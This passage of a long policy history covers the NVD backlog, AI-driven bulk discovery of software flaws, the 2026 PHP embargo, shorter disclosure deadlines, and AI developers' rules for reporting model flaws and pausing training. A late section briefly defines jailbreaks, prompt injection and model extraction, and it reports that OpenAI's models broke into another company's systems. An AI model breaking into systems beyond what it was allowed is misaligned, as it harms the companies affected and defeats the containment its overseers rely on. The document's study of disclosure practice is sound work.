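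In June 2025 the Democratic representatives Thompson and Lofgren (2025) asked GAO to assess both CVE and NVD. A year later, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a member of Congress planned to add CISA's role in CVE to the 2027 defence bill. In August CISA warned against rules so rigid that the programme could no longer adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). The warning is reasonable for procedures, because MITRE could hardly have taken in a rival numbering system within 74 days if a statute had specified who might assign numbers. But a law could guarantee the programme's funding and leave its procedures alone, which is close to what the House committee wanted in 2018.

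### How NVD stopped

NVD's troubles began in January 2021, when a larger company bought the contractor that did its enrichment. NIST uses contractors for nearly all of this work, and the contract was open only to small businesses. By July 2022 NIST's managers knew that the contractor could not bid again, and they had until February 2024 to find another. They missed that deadline, and enrichment almost stopped.

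At the same time, NIST lost CISA's funding for NVD, which had been nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year, about half of NVD's budget, and was nothing in 2024. The inspector general blamed the division chief in charge of NVD for being unwilling to ask for more money. NIST's lawyers replied that the division had asked, and that the institute's laboratories had lost about $20 million in the same year. NIST found $2.285 million in one-off funds for 2024, about 60 per cent of the missing CISA money.

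More than 50 security professionals wrote an open letter to Congress and the Secretary of Commerce on 12 April 2024, complaining about NIST's silence. NIST acknowledged a growing backlog on 25 April. On 29 May, NIST announced a new contract on its *National Vulnerability Database* page and said it expected to clear the backlog by the end of the financial year, 30 September.

The inspector general later checked whether NIST could have cleared the backlog by 30 September. About 13,000 records were waiting at the start of June. To clear them in four months while also handling new arrivals, NIST needed to process about 6,200 records a month, and it had never processed more than 5,000. Even a fully trained team working only on enrichment could have processed about 5,300 a month, which would have left some 3,600 records on 30 September. The actual team was in training until November and had other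 tasks, such as answering email.

On 13 November NIST called its estimate "optimistic" and blamed the format of data coming from outside contributors. CISA had been enriching records since May 2024, in a programme called Vulnrichment, and had invited NIST to announce it jointly. NIST did not join the announcement and was slow to use the results. Its system could not show who had supplied each piece of information, so CISA's work would have appeared under NIST's name. NIST did not finish changing the system until March 2025. Meanwhile, the two agencies were paying the same contractor, sometimes for the same work on the same flaw. The inspector general counted at least 21,000 duplicated tasks by the end of 2025.

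NIST's lawyers complained that the audit did not mention that the backlog coincided with the spread of artificial intelligence and a surge in vulnerability discoveries. The surge explains only part of the backlog. The first 13,000 records piled up over the four months when enrichment had nearly stopped, and a contract signed on time would have prevented most of that. From June 2024 to the end of 2025, with a new contractor in place, the backlog grew by about 740 records a month to more than 27,000 because records were arriving faster than the team could handle them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVD Revamps Operations as Vulnerability Reporting Surges* reported that by April 2025 NVD managers were describing the surge as their main problem.

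### The rule of 15 April 2026

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record, a change it announced in *NIST Updates NVD Operations to Address Record CVE Growth* (NIST, 2026). It would now give priority to flaws that CISA lists as already under attack, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that meets the government's definition of critical. NVD would still list all other flaws, but label them "Lowest Priority" and not schedule them for enrichment.

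NIST announced three other changes at the same time. It would stop routinely scoring flaws that the numbering authority had already scored. It would reanalyse a revised record only if the revision materially affected the enrichment. And it would move every backlogged record published before 1 March 2026, roughly 29,000 of them, into a "Not Scheduled" category. Users could email NIST to ask for a record to be enriched, and NIST would get to it as resources allowed.

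NIST attributed the decision to the volume of submissions. It enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026, before AI models began to find flaws in bulk that spring, were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said at a conference in Arizona the same day that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026)).

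NIST also reported that submissions had "increased 263%" between 2020 and 2025, but the increase was probably 163 per cent. NVD's yearly totals rose from about 18,300 to about 48,200, which makes the later figure 263 per cent of the earlier one. The difference does not weaken NIST's case, because a team that could process 42,000 records would have fallen behind either way.

The inspector general had sent NIST a draft of the audit on 2 April, 13 days before the announcement, and noted in the final version, published on 26 May, that the new rule agreed with the audit's recommendations. The audit may have hastened the decision but cannot have started it, because NIST had told analysts in June 2025 to stop scoring flaws that others had scored, though some analysts continued.

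In practice, NIST had been setting priorities for two years. It announced in April 2024 that it was already working on the most significant flaws first, but it had no deadline for doing so. The inspector general considered one weekday a reasonable limit and found that NIST had exceeded it for 34 per cent of 226 flaws that attackers were using. A written rule therefore did not require a new way of working, and NIST spent most of the 26 months coming to admit that it would no longer keep its old promise.

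### Adapting a norm or failing to keep it

| Problem | Date | Response | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christey warns that identifiers may run out | January 2007 | Board chooses a longer format | May 2013 | 6 years 4 months |
| MITRE leaves requests unanswered | February 2015 | MITRE publishes rules for numbering authorities | 18 November 2016 | 21 months |
| House committee recommends stable funding | 27 August 2018 | Planned amendment would write CISA's role into law | June 2026 | 7 years 10 months |
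| Enrichment at NVD nearly stops | February 2024 | NIST enriches only priority records | 15 April 2026 | 26 months |
| MITRE warns that its contract will expire | 15 April 2025 | CISA extends the contract | 16 April 2025 | 1 day |

MITRE and NIST took about the same time to change their written rules, but in opposite directions. MITRE kept its promise that a public flaw would get a number and found others to help. NIST reduced what it promised, which Help Net Security described as a defeat in *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026).

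NIST has a fair defence. The inspector general found that no law specifies what NVD must produce, though NIST's lawyers pointed to a statute that requires severity ratings for flaws in open-source software. Users are better off knowing that a record will stay incomplete than waiting for an analysis that won't be done. Putting the most dangerous flaws first is also sensible, since most flaws never lead to an attack. CERT/CC did something similar in the 1990s, when it limited its advisories to the problems that affected the most people.

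Whether the change counts as adaptation depends on whether someone else has taken over the work. For severity scores, others mostly have. By August 2025 nearly 80 per cent of the organisations contributing to CVE were supplying scores, and CISA was filling gaps. The scores NIST gave up were also less exact than they looked. The inspector general had specialists score 69 flaws twice, and the two sets of answers matched on every question for only eight flaws. Matching on every question is a severe test, because two people who agree on each of eight questions three times in four will agree on all eight only about one time in ten. NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and check each other's scores. It also argued that vendors may rate their own flaws too leniently, but gave the auditors no evidence of this.

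Nobody has taken over the lists of affected products. CISA stopped writing them in December 2024, partly because they took so long. Vendors can supply their own, but even large companies have had trouble with NIST's format, and NIST still takes additions to its product dictionary by email. In September 2026 CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) linked the plan to the rising number of flaws. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported that experts were sceptical, partly because the plan left out the problem of how to identify software. NIST has failed to keep a norm on product lists, and the written rule only formalises that failure.

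NVD's users seem to have reached that conclusion before NIST did. The inspector general surveyed people who had signed the 2024 open letter, and 75 per cent of those who replied were using NVD less than before the backlog. The respondents were already critics, so the figure probably overstates the loss of trust, but 80 per cent of them also thought that NVD provided data they could not get elsewhere. Large companies can buy a commercial database instead. A small office that runs an unusual program can email NIST to ask for a record to be completed, but only if it already knows that the flaw affects its software, which it was supposed to learn from the product list.

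## AI models that find flaws in bulk, 2025 to 2026

In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every new vulnerability. The same month, the AI developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, but only to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. By the end of November, CISA, OpenAI, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic had all written new rules, and Project Zero and Anthropic had announced dates for ending the 90-day disclosure window.

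### Dating the shock

The restricted release worked like an embargo on a tool, letting the partners find flaws and get them repaired before other people had a model as strong. That lead was short, since The Next Web dates Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak, which do similar work, to May. In June OpenAI started Patch the Planet, which lends its models to security researchers who work with the maintainers of open-source programs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* reported that a first five-day sprint found hundreds of potential issues and led to dozens of fixes.

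In 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reported its first case of criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. The criminals had planned to use it for mass attacks.

Insiders had expected something like this for at least a year. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (9 June 2025) announced rules for reporting flaws in other people's software, because the company expected them to become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. In February 2026, CISA warned of attacks on a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an AI agent from Hacktron AI had found by itself. Anthropic published its own disclosure policy, with a 90-day deadline, in March.

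April is still the best date for the shock, because from then on operators of large networks could not overlook the danger. On 16 April, deSouza (2026) wrote for Google in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that AI would eventually make code harder to attack, but that the transition "creates a critical window of risk". The same month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a wave of urgent updates.

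OpenAI had therefore written its first rule ten months before the shock. The only similar case of foresight is the CVE board's approval of longer CVE identifiers long before anyone needed them. But OpenAI's rule settled very little about timing. Under its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, OpenAI will usually publish a flaw only when the vendor or maintainer agrees. This gave vendors back a decision that Google and the Zero Day Initiative had taken from them after 2010.

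### Twice as many flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. According to the group's figures, reported by Greig (2026) in *Google*, vendors and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August. The CVE list had gained more than 67,000 entries that year by late September, and forecasters expected about 96,000 by the end of December, twice the total for 2025.

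Attacks also increased, but by less. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in the whole of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. The analysts thought attackers were using AI mainly to study patches, announcements and demonstration code, and so to exploit flaws that were already public. They did not attribute the rise to a surge in new zero-days.

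Cisco's research unit, Talos, found a wider gap. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that the number of published flaws rose 105 per cent in a year, while additions to CISA's list of flaws known to be under attack rose 37 per cent. If both figures are right, a published flaw's chance of reaching the list fell by about a third. Microsoft's releases follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. The company patched about 100 flaws a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. When Talos counted, attackers had used three of September's flaws and one of October's.

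The 37 per cent is probably too low. CISA adds a flaw only when it has evidence of an attack, which can take months to appear, so it may still add some of the autumn's flaws. The list also does not show how many victims each flaw had. The Next Web described a break-in at the workflow tool LangFlow through two flaws that CISA had not listed.

Even flaws that nobody attacks take up defenders' time. Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026) reports 1,252 flaws in Microsoft's November release and says that security teams had to weigh the danger of each against the chance that the fix would break something else. In 2001, CERT/CC's Shawn Hernan allowed twenty minutes to evaluate one vulnerability. At that rate, one person would need more than ten working weeks to evaluate Microsoft's November list.

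Talos expects the surge to pass. AI models are searching decades of old code and finding known kinds of flaw, and Talos has not seen them discover a new kind. Its researchers compare this with format string flaws, a type of programming error first recognised in 2000. Discoveries rose until 2005, then declined as programmers fixed the old cases and learned to avoid new ones. But format string flaws were a single kind of mistake with simple remedies, while AI models are finding many kinds, and a stronger model may find flaws in code that a weaker one has already searched. By late October, PHP, the programming language behind most websites, had been through a Mythos scan and two outside audits, but another critical flaw in it still came to light that month.

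### The PHP embargo

Embargoes were in trouble before the PHP case. One on a Linux flaw broke in May 2026. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a similar case that August. Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains web software written in OCaml, proposed a fix in public and saw strangers testing his server for the flaw within minutes. He then found that his own AI agents could work out how to exploit the flaw from a rough idea of it. He concluded that embargoes on open-source software no longer give defenders extra time.

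The PHP embargo was far larger. Nearly 70 per cent of websites use PHP, according to Sabin (2026) in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*. Two flaws in the language let a stranger without a password take control of a server under certain conditions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of one of the flaws |
| 30 July 2026 | The security company Calif begins an audit |
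| 11 August | Calif reports that the flaw allows a takeover; OpenAI reports the same cause |
| 24 August | The security company Wiz sends its own report |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more ways to attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' CVE identifiers appear online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 UTC | Calif posts a demonstration video by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | The software supplier Chainguard releases the fix early |
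| 21 October | PHP releases the patches, a day ahead of plan |

The first delay came from uncertainty and indecision, not secrecy. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the developer who noticed the problem in 2024 suspected that an attacker could use it, but nobody could find a way. The security team drafted several repairs, but one would have broken existing programs, another would have made it easier for attackers to crash servers, and a third required changes to many add-ons that outsiders maintain. The team decided by consensus and was afraid of choosing wrongly, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, called the delay "a structural failure". The security team has since begun changing its procedure to allow majority decisions.

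The hesitation ended when Calif reported a working attack that one of its researchers had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. From 11 August, the Foundation's security staff put the repair ahead of all other work, eventually working through weekends. The repair took 71 days. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security providers that spent those weeks preparing protections before anyone announced the flaws.

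The secret came out two days before the planned release on 22 October. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that the identifiers circulated with the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2. The posts gave no technical details. The Foundation still brought the release forward, although the distributors who package PHP for others were not ready. Calif deleted its video, but copies had already spread.

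Chainguard, one of those distributors, had received the patch under the embargo. It published fixed copies of the software more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that an embargo no longer applied once attackers were using the flaw. The PHP Foundation replied that it had found no working public exploit and that Chainguard had broken the embargo on its own. Lorenc stood by the decision but later apologised for the extra stress on the maintainers. Governments from the United States to Japan warned site owners to patch or consider going offline, and Wikipedia and 4chan took some or all of their services down while they patched.

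Observers disagree about whether the embargo worked. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, considered the cooperation exemplary until the last moment, when "that process broke down". Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thought the embargo had largely held, because the big hosting companies had time to prepare and the mass break-ins he had expected did not happen. He also thought everyone had been lucky, since both flaws were hard to exploit.

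The evidence so far favors Whittaker. For ten weeks, several companies, a volunteer project and more than one government kept the technical details from the public. But the details may have leaked to attackers, which would be more serious. Amazon detected attempts to exploit the flaws before the announcement, so a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, note that Amazon was unsure whether the attempts succeeded against real systems, and that no published evidence shows the attackers used AI.

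Katie Moussouris, who used to work on disclosure at Microsoft, compared the episode with a coordinated fix she had helped to organise in 2008, when many vendors together patched a flaw that Dan Kaminsky had found in the system that translates Internet names into addresses. Moussouris (2026) recalls in *PHP2Shell* that the vendors chose a patch that revealed little about the flaw, and that Kaminsky begged other researchers not to guess in public. A security company still published the details by accident after 13 days. In 2026 the leaks began before the patch was out. Moussouris argues that each new finder raises the odds of a leak, and that the research community has become too large to keep a flaw secret through polite requests.

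After the embargo, the older practice of disclosing a flaw before its fix was ready returned. On 23 October, two days after the PHP patches, details of a different PHP flaw became public. The project was still preparing the fix 27 days later, on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*).

### New rules, June to November 2026

The fastest response was aimed at the people who install patches. CISA's directive 26-04, of 10 June, gave federal agencies three days to fix the most serious flaws, the same deadline CISA had set for a single Ivanti flaw in May. Neither order binds private companies. Google saw one group of attackers exploit the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups within seven, which suggests that three days is demanding but about right. Also in June, a White House order provided for a clearinghouse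 for vulnerability information.

OpenAI published a procedure for embargoes on 21 October, the day of the PHP release. It applies to critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
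2. Organisations that protect many others get a head start. A hosting company can test a temporary defence, for example, or a security company can write filters that block attacks.
3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP they told a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force, the Office of the National Cyber Director, CISA and partners abroad.
4. When the fix and the publication plan are firm, the maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
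5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

An organisation's early access depends on its role in protecting others, the time it needs and its ability to keep a secret. The maintainers make the final decision. The people running the process would reconsider the date if the flaw leaked, attackers began to use it or the repair stalled.

Critics of the Organization for Internet Safety's 2004 guidelines had objected that closed groups leak and that early knowledge is worth money. OpenAI partly addresses the second objection in its procedure by promising to treat comparable organisations alike and leaving the choice to the maintainers, but it has no good answer to leaks. OpenAI did not set the length of the window, and asked maintainers and others to suggest one. It also asked whether a government or operator should ever use a flaw to patch its own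 systems after losing control of them.

Project Zero was the first well-known body to rewrite its deadline. On 13 November it ended the "90 + 30" policy it had followed since 2021. Silvanovich (2026) explained in *Policy and Disclosure* that a vulnerability reported now is much more dangerous to users than one reported a year ago, because attackers find flaws faster and several people are more likely to find the same one. Attackers can also work back from a patch to the flaw so quickly that the 30 days of silence after a patch gave "a false sense of secrecy". She added that Project Zero no longer had time to argue with each vendor about whether a flaw was fixed or deserved a grace period, because it was finding several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

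Under the new rule, Project Zero publishes the details on day 90 regardless of what the vendor has done. According to its policy page, this deadline will shorten to 60 days from 2 February 2027 and to 30 days from 3 January 2028. Flaws already under attack keep their seven-day deadline.

| Vendor releases the patch | Details published under the 2021 rule | Under the November 2026 rule | Under the 2028 rule |
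|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 30, before the patch |
| Day 85 | Day 115 | Day 90 | Day 30, before the patch |
| Day 100, with a grace period | Day 120 | Day 90, before the patch | Day 30, before the patch |

For now, the change gives users of a fast vendor's products more time before a flaw is published. A flaw patched on day 20 stays secret for another 70 days, although Silvanovich argued that secrecy after a patch is worth little. Project Zero benefits because nobody has to decide when to publish each flaw. Slow vendors lose the most. Without a grace period, Project Zero would have published about 15 per cent of the flaws it found between 2015 and July 2025 before a patch existed, compared with the actual 3 per cent.

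A 30-day limit would be even harder to meet. Of the large developers whose speed Project Zero had measured, only Linux's averaged less than 30 days. Microsoft still releases patches monthly, and a 30-day deadline would usually fall about two weeks after its last scheduled release. The company would therefore have roughly 15 days to prepare a fix, or it would have to issue more patches outside the schedule. When releases are five weeks apart, a flaw reported in the first few days after one would reach its deadline before the next.

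Anthropic followed three days later, on 16 November. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the window from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45, the limit CERT/CC chose in 2000, for all others. The new limits apply to flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45, and will turn to an outside coordinator if a maintainer has not replied within 15 days instead of 30.

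The new limits allow many exceptions. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress, and more for a flaw that is exceptionally hard to repair. The limits do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those that Anthropic's free scanning service sends straight to maintainers. Anthropic also agrees on a pace with a project before it sends many reports. The window opens only when Anthropic reports a flaw, so flaws waiting to be reported have no deadline. If rediscovery is as common as Anthropic believes, other people can find them in the meantime.

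Anthropic also admitted that some serious flaws it had reported to maintainers more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, and it gave those maintainers 30 more days. It had therefore not strictly enforced its original deadline, and the new one will show whether it is prepared to publish when a deadline passes.

| Step | Date | Time from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes its first disclosure policy | 9 June 2025 | 10 months before |
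| Anthropic publishes its first disclosure policy | March 2026 | 1 month before |
| CISA's directive 26-04 | 10 June 2026 | About 2 months |
| OpenAI's five-stage procedure | 21 October 2026 | About 6 months |
| Project Zero ends "90 + 30" | 13 November 2026 | About 7 months |
| Anthropic announces 30 and 45 days | 16 November 2026 | About 7 months |
| Anthropic's new limits take effect | 1 January 2027 | About 9 months |
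| Project Zero moves to 60 days | 2 February 2027 | About 10 months |
| Project Zero moves to 30 days | 3 January 2028 | About 21 months |

The first shorter disclosure window came about seven months after the shock, if Project Zero counts as a body whose practice others follow. By the same measure, CERT/CC took almost seven years to adopt its 45-day rule. General adoption has not happened yet and may not take the form that Google and Anthropic expect. Talos reports that some researchers now publish flaws immediately, without giving notice, because they reason that if one AI can find a flaw, any AI can.

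### How often two finders meet

The argument for a shorter window rests mainly on rediscovery. Anthropic wrote in November that it was seeing more rediscovery as models improved, but it gave no figure. The existing measurements date from 2017 and conflict, so evidence that the rate has changed since then has to come from individual flaws.

PHP is the best-documented example. Three parties reported the same underlying problem within 13 days, after it had gone unnoticed for more than a decade and unresolved for two years. Wiz's report is stronger independent evidence than OpenAI's, which counts for little because Calif was working in OpenAI's programme with one of its models. Lorenc told The Register that his team at Chainguard had found the same flaws in one night with a leading AI model, after one of the researchers mentioned that a PHP bug was coming. He was defending his decision to release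 early, so he had reason to stress how easy it was, but Madhavapeddy had reported much the same in August about a flaw of his own. Moussouris concluded that giving skilled people a hint amounts to disclosure.

These cases came from a year when many teams were using similar models to examine the same well-known programs, and nobody hears about the flaws that only one person found. Since 1 July, PHP's security team had published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, impossible to reproduce or duplicates. If the team published the number of duplicates separately, outsiders could begin to estimate the rate of duplicates.

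The rate at which second finders appear determines how much a shorter window helps. If a flaw has the same chance of a second finder on each day, and half of all flaws have one within T days, the share with a second finder by day t is 1 − 2^(−t/T).

| Half of flaws have a second finder within | Share by day 30 | Share by day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6% | 16% |
| 90 days | 21% | 50% |
| 13 days (the gap between Calif and Wiz) | 80% | 99% |

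Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 removes more than half of the risk that someone else finds the flaw first if rediscovery usually takes months, but only about a fifth if it usually takes two weeks. At the faster rate, researchers who publish at once have the more consistent position, and a 30-day window is hard to defend as protection against rediscovery. It could still be justified as a way to hurry the vendor, which was Google's original purpose in 2010. These estimates come from a crude model. Real rediscoveries tend to cluster in the first weeks, which would make the shorter window even less useful.

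### From patch to attack

The second part of the case is how quickly attackers act after a fix. Silvanovich called a gap of zero between patch and exploit "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". Strangers probed Madhavapeddy's server within minutes, which fits that model, but he had made the fix public before releasing it, and a probe only tests for the flaw. The BeyondTrust attackers took up to four days.

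Long before AI, skilled people could turn a patch into an exploit within hours, as one team did in 2003 with the patch for the flaw Blaster used. AI models seem to have reduced the skill needed more than the minimum time it takes. That is a serious change, because in the 1990s people who could not write an exploit themselves did most of the damage.

A shorter disclosure window does not help the many people who install patches late. Project Zero says vendors must deliver patches faster or protect users by other means while they wait. Faster patching is possible for a browser that updates itself, but it may not be for a hospital that has to test each patch on its equipment.

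### What the repair crew can manage

Software maintainers accept that models find flaws quickly, but object that a person still has to repair them. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors with limited time. One of them reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. AI helps the team group reports that share a cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. By the Foundation's count, the team had dealt with nearly seven worthless or repeated reports for every CVE it published. Whittaker noted that reports were rising while the number of contributors stayed about the same.

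Emily Fox (2026), writing for Red Hat, argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that speed cannot override "a human- (and trust-) driven process". Red Hat packages open-source software for companies and relies on early notice to prepare its versions. The PHP case supports her on both the human work and the trust. The repair took 71 days with people working around the clock, and it changed code that almost every web request uses, so an error could have broken a large part of the web. Chainguard broke trust by releasing early, but most of the companies in the embargo kept quiet.

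Under a 30-day limit, the deadline for the PHP flaw that Calif reported would have been 10 September. A 14-day extension would have moved it to 24 September, six days after OpenAI sent the maintainers further ways to attack and almost four weeks before the patch. Project Zero's 60-day limit would have ended on 10 October. Publishing on any of those dates would have told attackers about a flaw in most of the world's websites before a patch was available. Anthropic and Project Zero would probably both have made an exception. Anthropic's policy allows for unusually complex repairs, and Project Zero can delay when publication would cause very widespread harm, though it has granted only five exceptions in twelve years.

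Syed and Khan propose slowing disclosure at certain points by requiring a person to approve each step, such as telling a new company or publishing an advisory. The approval lapses if the evidence, the recipients or the text changes. An AI system may draft a message but cannot sign it. In a test, their program accepted all 25 valid requests and rejected all 650 invalid ones, but they wrote the test cases themselves, and nobody has used the program on a real flaw. Their framework addresses false or outdated claims, which burden maintainers, but it would have done little about Calif's video or a distributor that chose to publish.

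Anthropic has accepted some of the maintainers' arguments. It sends guidance with each report, includes a proposed patch where it can, and offers maintainers free access to its models, reasoning that AI can speed up repairs as it has sped up discovery. That may be enough for simple flaws. But the PHP team was delayed by disagreement over which repair to choose, since each one harmed somebody, and a model that writes patches quickly would have given it more options without resolving that disagreement.

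## How fast AI developers and governments have changed their own rules, 2018 to 2026

As AI developers cut the time they gave other companies to fix software flaws, they also rewrote the rules for their own systems. Those rules cover how outsiders report a flaw in a model, when a company should stop training one, and what it must disclose if a model gets past its restrictions. Some changed within days, and others have not yet reached most of the companies concerned.

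Until the summer of 2026, AI had no event like the Morris worm from which to measure how fast rules changed. For rules on language models, the fairest starting point is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and millions of people could see for themselves how such models fail. For rules on keeping models contained, it is 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems.

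### Reporting flaws in AI systems

AI systems often have flaws that are not coding mistakes. In a jailbreak, a user writes prompts that get a chatbot to break its safety rules. In prompt injection, a model reads a web page or email that contains instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. In model extraction, someone copies a model by training another model on its answers to a large number of questions. Longpre and colleagues therefore define a flaw broadly, as any condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects.

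Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how companies handle such reports. They looked for a disclosure policy or a bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, at each of 264 AI vendors drawn from the product lists of the research firm Gartner. For the 48 vendors whose policies mentioned AI, they also used archived copies to find when the wording had changed.

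The earliest change the study found was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. The study reports that the next came in 2020, when Asana, a project management software company, began accepting reports of prompt injection, but it gives the month as March in one passage and June in another. Both dates are unlikely because the term only came into use in September 2022. Changes were rare until 2023, when seven companies revised their policies. At least twenty did so in 2024 and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025.

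Few other companies follow Tripadvisor's security practices, so the first rule is better dated to 2023, when Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to state that they accepted reports of model extraction.

| Starting point | Date | Time to Google's and Microsoft's rules in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers ask whether machine learning can be secure | 2006 | 17 years |
| First public reports of AI incidents in the study | 2012 | 11 years |
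| First academic attack that extracts a model | 2016 | 7 years |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | At most 13 months |

By August 2025, only 18 per cent of the vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and 36 per cent had no channel for reporting a flaw of any kind. Among companies that supply large models, 48 per cent mentioned AI. These figures may understate what vendors do in practice, because a general policy can cover an AI flaw without naming it. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code, although its policy did not mention AI.

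Vendors that mention AI often do so to exclude certain reports. They nearly always accept a report that someone can read another customer's data, but only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them. Harmful content such as discrimination, abuse and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports about it. The incident data come largely from the press, which probably exaggerates the 41 per cent figure, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

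The vendors' reasons are partly good. OpenAI said in its policy that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate flaws it can fix directly, and Google noted in its policy that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who tries it. Coordinated disclosure was built around patches, and a 90-day window has no clear end if the only remedy is to retrain the model and the retrained model may fail in a slightly different way. That is a reason to handle reports of these problems differently, though, and eight vendors had set up a separate address or form for them without offering a reward.

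In March 2025 Longpre and a larger group of researchers proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted standard report forms, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a central service to send each report to every company it concerned. The central service matters because one jailbreak can work on models from several developers, each with its own form. The reporting system FLARE-AI, released about 15 months later in June 2026, was their attempt to build the forms and the service.

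Someone reporting a problem through FLARE-AI first answers a few questions that classify it, and the form then shows only the further questions that apply. Six fields are compulsory. The design was a compromise between finders, who wanted a short form, and the staff who sort reports, who wanted detail. Finders can download the finished report, which other organisations' software can read, or send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. Existing forms ranged from seven fields at one of OpenAI's channels to 53 at MITRE, and only three of the twelve systems compared let finders stay anonymous. CERT/CC, MITRE, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in the work. But the law does not require developers to accept reports from FLARE-AI, and a form cannot make them act on one.

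### Promises to stop

AI companies were quicker to write safety frameworks, documents in which a company says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, less than ten months after ChatGPT's release, and committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. UK government guidance issued that autumn also advised companies to be ready to pause. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates the company's first framework to December 2023.

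At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. About a dozen companies had one by early 2025, although several signatories did not. If that counts as general adoption, it took a little over two years from the release of ChatGPT. The deadline probably helped, since a company that missed it would have had to explain itself at a public event. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing research group METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features the frameworks tend to share.

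In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, about two years and five months after making it. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards, the world could end up less safe. OpenAI had given itself similar freedom in April 2025, when it revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

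Anthropic's argument is serious, but it was just as strong in September 2023, when the company made the promise. The promise had since become harder to keep. A promise to pause requires nothing of a company until its models become dangerous enough to trigger it, so the fact that companies readily made such promises for years is weak evidence that they will keep them. CERT/CC's 45-day rule, by contrast, required it to publish flaws from the first weeks, and it has kept the rule for 26 years.

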